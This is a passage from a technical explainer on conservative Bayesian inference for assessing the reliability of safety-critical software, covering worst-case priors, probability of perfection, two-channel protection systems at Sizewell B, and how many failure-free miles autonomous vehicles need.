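Return to the assessor who is 90% confident in 10⁻⁴, and suppose the regulator requires 99% confidence in 10⁻³. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 99 to 1, an elevenfold increase. Each success multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. The number of successes needed is

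n = ln 11 / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 2,663

The Beta curve that matched the same belief appeared to make any testing unnecessary. The uniform prior ignores the belief and requires 4,602 successes. How far CBI departs from that figure depends on the assessor's starting point:

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Successes needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,543 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
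| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

CBI requires fewer tests than the classical rule when prior confidence is above about 61%, and more when it is below. The last row needs no tests because anyone who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ is already at least that confident that it is at most 10⁻³.

CBI loses its advantage when b is close to y. If the assessor with 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ has to support a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the two points of the worst prior are so close together that the tests barely distinguish between them. Reaching 99% confidence then takes about 48,000 successes, against about 31,000 under the classical rule. No amount of testing can support a bound tighter than y, because the worst prior can put all its probability above that bound.

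### A worst prior is a device, not a belief

The two questions have different worst priors, even though the belief and the test record are the same. The worst prior for the expected pfd puts its second point where it adds most to the average, while the one for confidence in b puts it just above b. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for one question to answer the other, since any such mistake makes the system look better than the evidence justifies.

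The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. After the 2,663 successes in the last example, the worst prior for the expected pfd has its second point at about 0.0005. Both of its points are below 10⁻³, so an assessor who used it to find the confidence in 10⁻³ would get 100%. The worst case is 99%, so a regulator who required 99.5% would wrongly accept the system. Using the worst prior for confidence in 10⁻³ to find the expected pfd gives 0.000109, when the worst case is 0.000115.

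For a similar reason, an assessor cannot carry a worst prior forward from one batch of tests to the next. In the example with y = 0.0005 and 99% confidence, z was about 0.02 after 50 tests. Suppose the system passes another 50 and the assessor updates the same two points again. The result is 0.000527, which is lower than the actual worst case after 100 tests, 0.000537, where z is about 0.01. The assessor has to go back to the original belief and search again for the worst prior, using all 100 tests.

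In *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) argue that the whole set of priors that fit the stated belief represents what the assessor thinks. The two-point prior is the member of that set that gives the worst answer, so the assessor need not believe that the pfd is exactly 0.0005 or exactly 0.02. The set stays the same throughout, as a prior belief should. Each new observation updates every member of it, and a different member may then give the worst answer.

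The worst prior may not belong to the set of allowed priors. For a credible bound, the second point must be above b, but the result gets worse as that point approaches b. No allowed prior is therefore the worst, although allowed priors can give results arbitrarily close to the reported value. The bound is still valid, but it would not be with any smaller safety margin.

### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

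Statisticians used sets of priors well before 2011. In robust Bayesian analysis, they vary the prior, and sometimes the likelihood, and calculate the highest and lowest posterior answers. If the two are close, the choice of prior does not matter much. Researchers in imprecise probability go further and describe belief itself with ranges instead of single probabilities. *Fixed-Point Characterisations* builds on results about robust priors from the early 1990s, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) places CBI close to both traditions.

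CBI uses much of the same mathematics as robust Bayesian analysis, but for a different purpose. According to Salako and Muhammad, a robust analyst wants to know how much the answer depends on the prior, whereas a conservative assessor wants to know whether the worst answer is still acceptable. They compare CBI to the decision rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, where the actions are accepting or rejecting the system.

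The example with 50 successes and 99% prior confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005 shows the difference. Depending on the rest of the prior, the expected pfd after the tests ranges from 0 to 0.000573. It is 0 if the prior puts 99% of its probability on a perfect system and 1% on a system that always fails, since the first success eliminates the second possibility. A robust analyst would conclude that the answer depends heavily on the prior. But if a pfd of 0.001 is acceptable for the plant, a conservative assessor can accept the system, because even the highest expected pfd is below that limit.

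Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, used both approaches on an underwater robot that finds and turns valves. They modelled a mission as a series of steps between states, such as searching, low visibility and catastrophic failure, and had to estimate the probability of each step from operating data.

For common events they used imprecise probability. Their prior range for the probability of returning from low visibility to normal operation was 0.1 to 0.4. After 49 simulated missions the range had narrowed to 0.27 to 0.33, which contains the value of 0.3 built into the simulation. If the data had fallen outside the prior range, the range could have widened, which would have been a sign to the operators that conditions had changed.

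The simulated robot had never failed catastrophically, so they used CBI to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They started from 90% confidence that such a failure could not happen in the state concerned, and obtained a worst-case estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the 10⁻⁵ used in the simulation. That overestimate seems modest for an event with no data, though a single simulated case is weak evidence.

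### Whether the method is too pessimistic

One objection to CBI is that the worst prior is usually implausible, so a regulator who insists on it may reject good systems or demand tests that a reasonable person would consider unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad compared CBI with Bayesian inference from a uniform prior. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Showing a 99% chance that the next 46 demands would all succeed required 4,602 failure-free demands with the full uniform prior and 46,861 with CBI.

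The assessor in this comparison has almost no favourable knowledge about the system, because the uniform prior gives only a 0.01% chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. The uniform prior assigns most of the remaining 99.99% to terrible systems that a few tests would expose, whereas the worst prior assigns it to mediocre systems that are hard to expose. The extra 42,000 tests are needed because the assessor doesn't know which prior is right. Someone with grounds for believing that a faulty system would be terrible can state that belief and avoid most of the extra tests.

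Salako and Muhammad make this reply in general terms, arguing that CBI is only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and the observations allow. A disappointing result therefore means that the evidence does not rule out an unfavourable possibility, and the assessor can look for evidence that does. In the later paper, they also prove that as the assessor states more beliefs, by dividing the range of possible values ever more finely and giving a probability to each part, the best and worst answers both converge on the ordinary Bayesian answer.

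The reply is mathematically correct, but it helps in practice only if assessors have more beliefs to state. Many will not, for the same reason that a full prior was unattractive. An assessor who adds invented probabilities until the bound looks reasonable ends up with an invented prior, as with the Beta distribution. When assessors have no more beliefs to state, the pessimistic answer seems the honest one, and the developer's best option is to run more tests or find another kind of evidence.

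CBI makes worst-case assumptions about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, but it is not conservative about the beliefs the assessor does state, which it accepts as given. Suppose the assessor who stated 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ should have stated only 50%. After 2,663 successes, the worst-case odds that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ would then be 11 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. Confidence would be about 92% instead of 99%, so the doubt would be about eight times as large as reported.

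The belief therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues, writing about safety systems in vehicles, suggest starting with the proportion of similar systems that passed similar verification and later turned out, after long use, to be free of safety faults. They would then reduce this figure somewhat to allow for flaws in the historical data. Few industries keep records good enough to distinguish 90% from 95%, and in the 10⁻³ example that difference changes the number of tests needed by about 830.

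## Using evidence that the system may be fault-free or better than its predecessor

An assessor who cannot choose between 90% and 95% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ may be able to defend a different kind of prior belief. There may be good reasons to think that a simple program has no faults, that two protection systems rarely fail together, or that a new system is no worse than one with a long safe record, and CBI can use any of these beliefs.

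### Reasons to believe that a system is perfect

A perfect system contains no fault that could cause a failure in its intended use. Littlewood and Rushby prefer "perfect" to "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed written requirements, which are often wrong. Perfection concerns only the failures that the safety case has to rule out.

The most important evidence that a system is fault-free is its simplicity. At Sizewell B, nobody thought the primary system's complex software could plausibly be perfect, but the hardware system did so little that its engineers might have claimed it had no design faults. For software, Littlewood and Rushby would also want a formal specification, which states mathematically what the program must do, good reasons to think that the specification captures the critical properties, and a formal proof that the program meets it. Some doubt would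 remain, because the specification may omit a plant condition and the proof tool may have a fault.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aircraft certification already depends on the belief that software is fault-free. DO-178C sets 26 objectives for Level D software and 71 for the more critical Level A, yet nobody can calculate how much the extra 45 reduce the failure rate. Most of the work is examining requirements and code, which can reveal faults but does not measure how often they cause failures. On their account, the extra objectives make certifiers more confident that the software has no faults of the relevant kind.

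### Updating a belief in perfection

Suppose the assessor gives a probability α to perfection and states no other belief. The worst prior resembles the one for a belief about a bound y. The probability α sits at zero, where a system passes every test, and the remaining 1 − α sits just above b, where a system passes n tests with a probability of almost (1 − b)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the pfd is at most b:

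P(pfd ≤ b | n successes) ≥ α / [α + (1 − α)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Take α = 0.7 and b = 10⁻³. The odds start at 7 to 3 and must reach 99 to 1 for 99% confidence, which is a 42.4-fold increase. Each success multiplies them by 1/0.999, so the number of successes needed is

n = ln 42.4 / −ln 0.999 ≈ 3,746

A belief in perfection is stronger than a belief that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, but for this claim it saves few tests:

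| Prior confidence | Successes needed if the belief is "pfd at most 10⁻⁴" | Successes needed if the belief is "perfect" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,103 | 4,593 |
| 70% | 4,162 | 3,746 |
| 90% | 2,663 | 2,397 |
| 95% | 1,834 | 1,650 |

The saving is about 10% in every row, so an assessor who only needs to support 10⁻³ has little reason to argue for perfection. Such an argument matters much more for tighter bounds. No number of tests can support 10⁻⁵ if the only prior belief concerns 10⁻⁴, but an assessor with α = 0.7 can reach 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ after about 375,000 successful tests.

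The formula gives confidence in the bound b, not in perfection itself. If the assessor has stated only α, testing does not raise the worst-case probability of perfection, because an imperfect system could have a pfd so close to zero that it would pass any number of tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues addressed this in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015). They added a second belief, that the pfd is below some y with probability 1 − x, and still found the result too conservative to be useful. With α = 0.7 and x = 0.1, the worst-case probability of perfection cannot rise above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. They suggest that the assessor look through the priors that fit the stated beliefs and exclude any that seem unreasonable, but only before seeing the test results.

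### Claims about a whole operating life

The owner of a reactor wants the protection system to work on every demand in its life, and the pfd is only a means of working out how likely that is. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance of no failures requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁴ for a life of 100 demands, 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ for 10,000.

If the probability that a system is fault-free is at least α, the chance that it will never fail is also at least α, however many demands it receives. An upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) doesn't guarantee a minimum chance that holds for any number of demands. For example, an assessor might be 99% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, but a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would have only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 100,000 demands without failure. With α = 0.7, that chance is at least 70%.

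Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out another advantage of claiming perfection. Unlike a pfd, the claim still holds when a customer installs the product in a plant where demands occur with different frequencies, provided that the range of possible demands and the required responses are the same.

Regulators are unlikely to accept a probability of perfection alone. Someone who is 90% sure that flight software has no catastrophic fault must still consider the 10% chance that it has one, in which case it might crash one flight in a hundred. Testing can show that such a high failure rate is unlikely, with far fewer tests than it would take to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ directly.

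### Why two failure probabilities do not multiply

Sizewell B's two protection systems form a "one-out-of-two" system, which fails only if both fail on the same demand. Multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) gives the pfd of the combined system only if they fail independently. In several experiments, however, programs written separately by different teams failed together more often than independence would imply.

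The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. If the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two pfds would give 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low.

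Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem when one channel is so simple that it may be perfect. Let pA be the pfd of the complex channel A, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect.

- If B is perfect, the system cannot fail.
- If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that B fails on every demand on which A fails.

The system can therefore fail only if B is imperfect and A fails on the demand in question. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives. Whether B is imperfect does not, because B either contained a fault or did not when its developers finished it. For known values of pA and pB, the two events are independent, so

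P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two probabilities is now valid, but B's chance of being imperfect is harder to justify than a pfd. Meeting Sizewell B's overall requirement of 10⁻⁷ this way would require 99.99% confidence that the simple system had no faults.

In practice, an assessor is unsure of both pA and pB, and the doubts may be linked because one misunderstanding of the plant can put faults in both channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, found a bound that holds however the doubts are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the two doubts. For example, an assessor with 99% confidence that pA is at most 10⁻³, and 95% confidence that pB is at most 10⁻², can have at least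 94% confidence that the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

A shared misunderstanding can also dominate the result. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* assigns a probability of 10⁻⁵ to a common cause that defeats both channels, citing a limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. If pA and pB are both 10⁻³, the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel could remove only the 10⁻⁶ term.

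Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that the worst-case assumption about B can become optimistic once testers record each channel separately. If A fails on a test that B handles correctly, the assumption implies that B is certainly perfect, because an imperfect B would have failed too, and therefore that the system can never fail. Popov found that the predictions stay conservative when neither channel fails, but are not guaranteed to do so after a failure.

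### Doubt about independence

When neither channel is simple enough to be perfect, an assessor can state a belief about how their failures are related. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) took up this idea in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* after talking to engineers who were licensing a two-channel system with a required pfd of 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other. They thought these figures were cautious enough that multiplying them would be safe even if the channels' failures were somewhat related.

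Littlewood and Povyakalo ask how likely it is that the channels are "not worse than independent", meaning that the system's pfd is no higher than the product of the two channel pfds. Let d be the doubt in this. If the claim is false, the worst case is the one described earlier for Sizewell B, in which the system is only as good as its better channel. Before any tests, therefore,

expected pfd ≤ (1 − d) × pfdA × pfdB + d × pfdA

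where A is the better channel. In the engineers' case, a 10% doubt gives a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, about eleven times the requirement.

Tests of the whole system reduce the bound as they do for a single system. In one example, both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³ and the doubt, d, is 0.1, so the bound starts at about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt has fallen to 3.7%.

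Testing helps the engineers much less, because even their worst case of 10⁻⁴ is unlikely to cause a failure in a few thousand demands. After 5,000 successes, their bound would still be about 7 × 10⁻⁶. It could never fall below 10⁻⁶, the product of the channel claims, so any remaining doubt about independence keeps it above the requirement.

The main difficulty is justifying d. Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most convincing as a way for a regulator to challenge a claim. The regulator can work out how small d would have to be for the developer's figure to hold, then ask what evidence supports so little doubt.

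### A replacement for a proven system

A developer who replaces an old system, or moves it to a new site, usually has a long record from before the change. IEC 61508 allows "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach defends this restriction by arguing that software can behave very differently after a slight change in its inputs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, reply that small changes seldom make a system drastically less reliable, so the old record remains relevant, though less so.

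They ask the assessor for a probability φ that the new situation, B, is no worse than the old one, A. The reasons might be of several kinds:

- The developer has fixed known faults. The doubt then depends on how often such fixes have made similar systems worse.
- The developer has added an independent safety monitor. If it works as intended, B can fail only on demands that A would also have failed, so B is no worse whatever A's pfd was.
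- Situation A was a stress test, in which testers made difficult kinds of demand more frequent than they are in real use.

The assessor also states a confidence θ that each pfd meets an ambitious engineering target. The calculation then finds the worst joint prior for the two pfds, because beliefs about A and B affect each other.

In one example, a company has driven an autonomous vehicle in one city and wants to move to another. It needs 95% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents in the second city is at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, which is close to the American average for human drivers. It is 90% confident that the rate in each city is at most 10⁻¹⁰, and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. The formula of Salako and colleagues gives these results:

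| Miles without a fatality in the first city | Miles without a fatality needed in the second |
|---|---|
| Not used | 75 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The driving record from the first city can reduce the new driving required by more than three-quarters. But a record of only one safe mile makes the requirement slightly stricter, and an enormous record makes it much stricter.

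Both effects come from possibilities that the company's stated beliefs do not exclude. The vehicle might be safe in the second city exactly when it is terrible in the first. One safe mile rules out the most extreme of these cases, which reduces confidence that the vehicle is safe in the second city. The vehicle might also be almost perfect in the first city and just miss the target in the second. Ten billion safe miles make this more likely, because a vehicle with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile would be expected to have about one fatal accident over that distance.

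Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience does not support such beliefs. They advise the assessor to look for evidence that would rule out those beliefs and to state it as a further belief. For example, the improvement from the added monitor does not depend on how good A was. They also warn that choosing whichever form of belief gives the best answer would be unethical and dangerous.

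Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the same approach to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. They set φ at 0.9 because difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This comparison is a good reason to expect summer driving to be safer, but it does not justify the specific value of 0.9.

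### Expanding operation in stages

Developers often begin with a few units of a new system and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a safe record justifies when α is the only prior belief. If an imperfect system has a pfd of q, the chance that the system handles m more demands after n successes is

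[α + (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor uses the value of q that makes this chance lowest. For large n, the answer depends only on α and on the ratio of m to n:

| α | As many demands again | Five times as many | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 65% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 81% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 94% | 90% |

The calculation can also be inverted to give a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident stays above a required level. For a required level of 95%, an α of 0.92 gives a horizon five times as long as the past record. The horizon grows with the record, so the developer can justify more operation over time.

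A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total distance driven grows with the square of time. A horizon of five times the past distance then lasts only 1.45 (√6 − 1) times as long as the period so far. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

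Rushby and colleagues had earlier used the same idea to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights, when the fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. The tests need only support confidence in the first six months of operation with a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

If α really is 0.92, accepting a 5% risk at every stage cannot raise the chance of an accident over the system's life above 8%. But the first users depend almost entirely on α being right. If it is too high, they bear the extra risk before anyone has a record that could reveal the mistake.

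The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where a simple safety monitor could plausibly be perfect. Makers of road vehicles update their software often, so they would need to show that each version was no worse than the last. How to combine the two kinds of argument was still an open question in 2022.

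### Can anyone justify a probability of perfection?

Critics can object that α is a guess. Every program is either perfect or not, and nobody can run one program many times to see how often it turns out perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, answer that α can describe a development process. They treat developing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written for a given problem using a given method, and α is the share of draws that are perfect. An assessor can then learn about α from earlier products of the same process, much as testers learn about a pfd from many demands.

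This gives α a clear meaning, but the data are weaker than test data. A tester knows whether each demand succeeded, but nobody knows for certain that an old product was perfect, even if it ran for a long time without failing. The new product also may not be typical of the earlier ones.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing belief in perfection with belief in a pfd so small that it hardly matters over the period in question. Long safe operation of earlier products can support that belief directly. However, the bound then has a floor again, at whatever small value the assessor chose.

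Even knowing for certain which earlier products were perfect would support only moderate values of α. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible proportion of perfect products as equally likely, then learns that all k earlier products were perfect. The probability that the next one is perfect is then (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 90% for eight products and 99% for 98. Sizewell B's target would have required 99.99% for the simple channel, which would take 9,998 perfect products.

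How much an error in α matters depends on the claim. If α should have been 50% instead of 70%, the 3,746 successes in the earlier example still give 97.7% confidence in the 10⁻³ bound, instead of 99%. For a claim about a very long operating life, the guaranteed chance of no failures falls from 70% to 50%, because the tests cover too little of that life to make up the difference.

Researchers have proposed collecting better evidence. Rushby and colleagues wanted to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should have prevented. They would then compare the answers with service records. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called for companies and regulators to study how often accepted safety claims have proved wrong, and by how much. In 2013,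 Strigini and Povyakalo thought that, for the time being, their approach would be most useful to organisations that keep good records of their own products.

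## Updating after failures and predicting future operation

The bounds so far apply to a system that has not failed. But a protection system may fail during its tests, and a large fleet of vehicles will eventually have accidents. An assessor must then decide how much a failure should count against the system and how much further evidence could make up for it. Both answers depend on whether the safety case must support a bound on the failure rate or a prediction about future operation.

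### How a failure changes the worst prior

If a system handles n demands correctly and fails on r others, the likelihood of that record for a given pfd p is

pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ

Without failures, the likelihood falls steadily as p rises. With even one failure, it is zero at p = 0, rises to a peak at the observed failure rate, r/(n + r), and then falls. A record that includes a failure is therefore unlikely for an extremely reliable system as well as for a very unreliable one, because a system with a pfd close to zero would hardly ever fail.

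A single failure is a serious problem for an assessor whose only belief is 90% confidence that the pfd is at most y. That belief allows a prior that puts the whole 90% at a pfd of zero. The failure rules out a pfd of zero and so removes that 90%, leaving the worst-case confidence in any useful bound at zero however many successes follow.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, solved this by adding a second belief, that the failure rate cannot be lower than some tiny value ℓ. They then proved that the worst prior for confidence in a bound b, where b is above y, still has only two points:

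- The probability 1 − x goes to ℓ or to y, whichever makes the record less likely. The likelihood has a single peak, so its lowest value between ℓ and y must be at one end.
- The probability x goes just above b, or to the observed failure rate if that is higher.

Writing p₁ and p₂ for these two points gives

worst-case odds = [(1 − x)/x] × (p₁/p₂)ʳ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]ⁿ

When r = 0, this becomes the earlier formula for a failure-free record, and ℓ has no effect. Each failure multiplies the odds by p₁/p₂, which can be extremely small.

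### How many miles an autonomous vehicle would need

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to autonomous vehicles, treating each mile as a demand and a fatal accident as a failure. They assumed that the probability of a fatal accident is the same for every mile and independent of what happens on other miles, an assumption discussed in the next section. Their benchmark was the 2013 US fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

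In the example, a company aims to be a hundred times safer than that, so y is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before road testing, it is either 90% or 10% confident that it has succeeded. The value of ℓ is 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or engine can fail on a highway however good the software is. The 90% confidence might come from a simple safety monitor, separate from the machine-learned driving system, that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

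They compared their results with a widely cited study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who had used classical statistics. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs the following distances without a fatality:

| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% prior confidence | 69 million |
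| CBI, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

By the same formula, CBI needs fewer miles than the classical method if prior confidence is above about 49%. Even the lowest figure in the table was unattainable at the time. Zhao and colleagues reported in the study's 2020 journal extension that Waymo, then a leading developer, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. These figures are now out of date, but the comparison between the methods doesn't depend on them.

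As in the reactor example, CBI loses its advantage when the claim is close to the company's target. With 90% prior confidence, CBI needs more miles than the classical method for any bound tighter than about 1.3 times y.

The method is much more practical for modest claims. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that work in restricted industrial or agricultural areas, with a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claim of 10⁻³. With 90% prior confidence in the target, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles for 95% confidence in the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the classical rule.

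### What a fatality costs

The advantage of CBI disappears once there has been a fatal accident. Zhao and colleagues calculated the total miles needed for 95% confidence in two cases, using 90% prior confidence for CBI:

| Method | 1 fatality, bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 fatalities, bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.243 billion | 4.97 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.948 billion | 6.33 billion |
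| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| CBI | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures are not directly comparable with the others. The standard formula for a one-sided test reproduces both if they are the miles that a fleet whose true rate equals the bound must drive to show that it is better than human drivers. The Bayesian figures support the stronger claim that the rate is below the bound itself. The uniform prior is a fairer comparison for CBI, which needs about 3 times as many miles as the uniform prior with one fatality and 12 times as many with 43.

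Most of this difference comes from ℓ. The worst prior places the company's 90% belief at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, the chance of a fatality in 3.88 billion miles is only about 1 in 260,000, so the accident is strong evidence that the vehicle does not belong to the good group. If the company could justify an ℓ of 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement with one fatality would fall from 3.88 to about 2.2 billion miles. The choice of ℓ made no difference before the accident but can nearly halve the requirement after it, so an assessor should justify ℓ as carefully as the main belief.

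The theorem also gives the distance a company must drive after a fatality to support the same claim as before. Suppose a company has one fatal accident after driving the 69 million safe miles that support the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. It then needs about 1.5 billion more miles without another fatality. With the uniform prior, the company would have driven 275 million miles before the accident and would need only about 160 million more. As the safe record before the accident grows very long, the extra distance under CBI approaches 1/y, about 9.2 billion miles here, whatever the prior confidence.

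A further belief can reduce this penalty. For example, the company might have reason to think that most of its 90% is near y, where one fatality would be less surprising.

### Why a falling trend is not enough

Fatal accidents are so rare that developers and regulators have looked for more frequent events to measure. One such event is the disengagement, in which a human safety driver takes over from the automated system. California required companies to report disengagements, and Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528.

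The analysts used software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the time between failures as developers find and repair faults. They compared each model's earlier predictions with what happened next and corrected the consistent errors. Their best estimate was that Waymo's vehicles had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. The data were coarse because Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the analysts had to place the events at random within each month.

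Zhao and colleagues considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe. The disengagement rate depends on the human driver as well as the vehicle. As the vehicle improves, the driver may trust it more, pay less attention and miss some remaining dangers. Drivers also take over when nothing is wrong, and a company judged on its disengagements has a reason to discourage them from doing so.

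Even if danger could be measured perfectly, a series of improvements would not guarantee that the newest version is better than the last one. A growth model cannot detect a bad update until the vehicle fails again, so an assessor needs evidence about the current version before approving it.

### Restarting the test after a fix

The same difficulty arose with the protection software at Sizewell B. If the system failed one of its planned test demands, engineers would have to remove the fault, because a regulator would not accept a protection system with a known fault. It was less clear what test the repaired system should face.

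One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright (1997) pointed out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that this ignores the failure, although it seemed cautious because it also gave the system no credit for its earlier successes. An early failure may indicate careless development or an overcomplicated design, and repairing one fault would fix neither.

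Restarting the test also gives a poor system unlimited attempts. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ would pass 4,602 demands in a row about once in 100 attempts, so engineers who kept restarting would eventually get a pass, even without repairing the system.

Littlewood and Wright instead kept every failure in the record and assumed that repairs left the pfd unchanged. Starting from a uniform prior, they calculated how many demands in total were needed for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and how many for a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. They chose 46 so that both requirements need 4,602 demands if there are no failures.

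| Failures so far | Total demands for the bound of 10⁻³ | Total demands for the next 46 to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the system fails on its 1,000th demand, it must then pass 5,635 more to meet the bound, about 1,000 more than a restarted test would require. If it fails on the 4,602nd demand, it must pass only 2,033 more. For this requirement, restarting the test is therefore too lenient after a failure on any of the first 2,032 demands and stricter than necessary after a failure later than the 2,033rd.

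For the prediction, restarting the test after a failure is always too lenient. Even a system that fails on the last demand of the original test needs 4,627 more successes. Littlewood and Wright proved that restarting is too lenient for any prediction about more than one demand. They prefer predictions partly for this reason and partly because a plant's owner wants to know how the system will perform.

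A failure affects the two requirements so differently because a prediction over a few dozen demands depends mainly on the expected pfd, which is (r + 1)/(n + r + 2) under a uniform prior. The first failure roughly doubles this value, and the system needs about twice as many demands to bring it back down. The 99% bound includes a margin above the expected pfd, and this margin shrinks as the record grows. The bound is 4.6 times the expected pfd with no failures, but 3.3 times with one failure in 6,635 demands.

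At Sizewell B it was convenient to run the demands in batches, for example with all the pipe breaks of one kind together. A failure in the first batch is then not the first failure in a random sequence, so testers have to finish all the batches before applying the rule. They can still apply it then because it depends only on the total numbers of demands and failures. If there were one failure in 4,602 demands, they would need 2,033 more demands to meet the bound.

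Assuming that a repair changes nothing is pessimistic if the repair works. Littlewood and Wright defend the assumption because the removed fault's contribution to the pfd is unknown and may have been tiny. But the assumption is optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault, and they acknowledge that their model does not cover this case. A developer who wants to use the old record therefore needs separate evidence that the repaired version is no worse, just as for a replacement system.

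### The chance of surviving the next m demands

Littlewood and Wright's predictions rely on a complete uniform prior, which few assessors believe. Salako and Muhammad removed this requirement with a theorem published in November 2025. The assessor divides the possible pfds into bands, such as "up to 10⁻⁶", "10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴" and "above 10⁻⁴", and assigns a probability to each. From these probabilities, the theorem gives the lowest chance that the next m demands will all succeed, given n successes and r failures.

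The worst prior puts each band's probability at a single point. Two values of the pfd, one below the observed failure rate and one above it, determine where the points go:

- Bands entirely below the lower value have their probability at their bottom end. This makes the observed failures as surprising as possible for a good system, so the belief that the system is good loses most of its weight.
- Bands between the two values have their probability at their top end.
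- Bands entirely above the upper value have their probability at their bottom end, because worse systems would probably have failed more often already.
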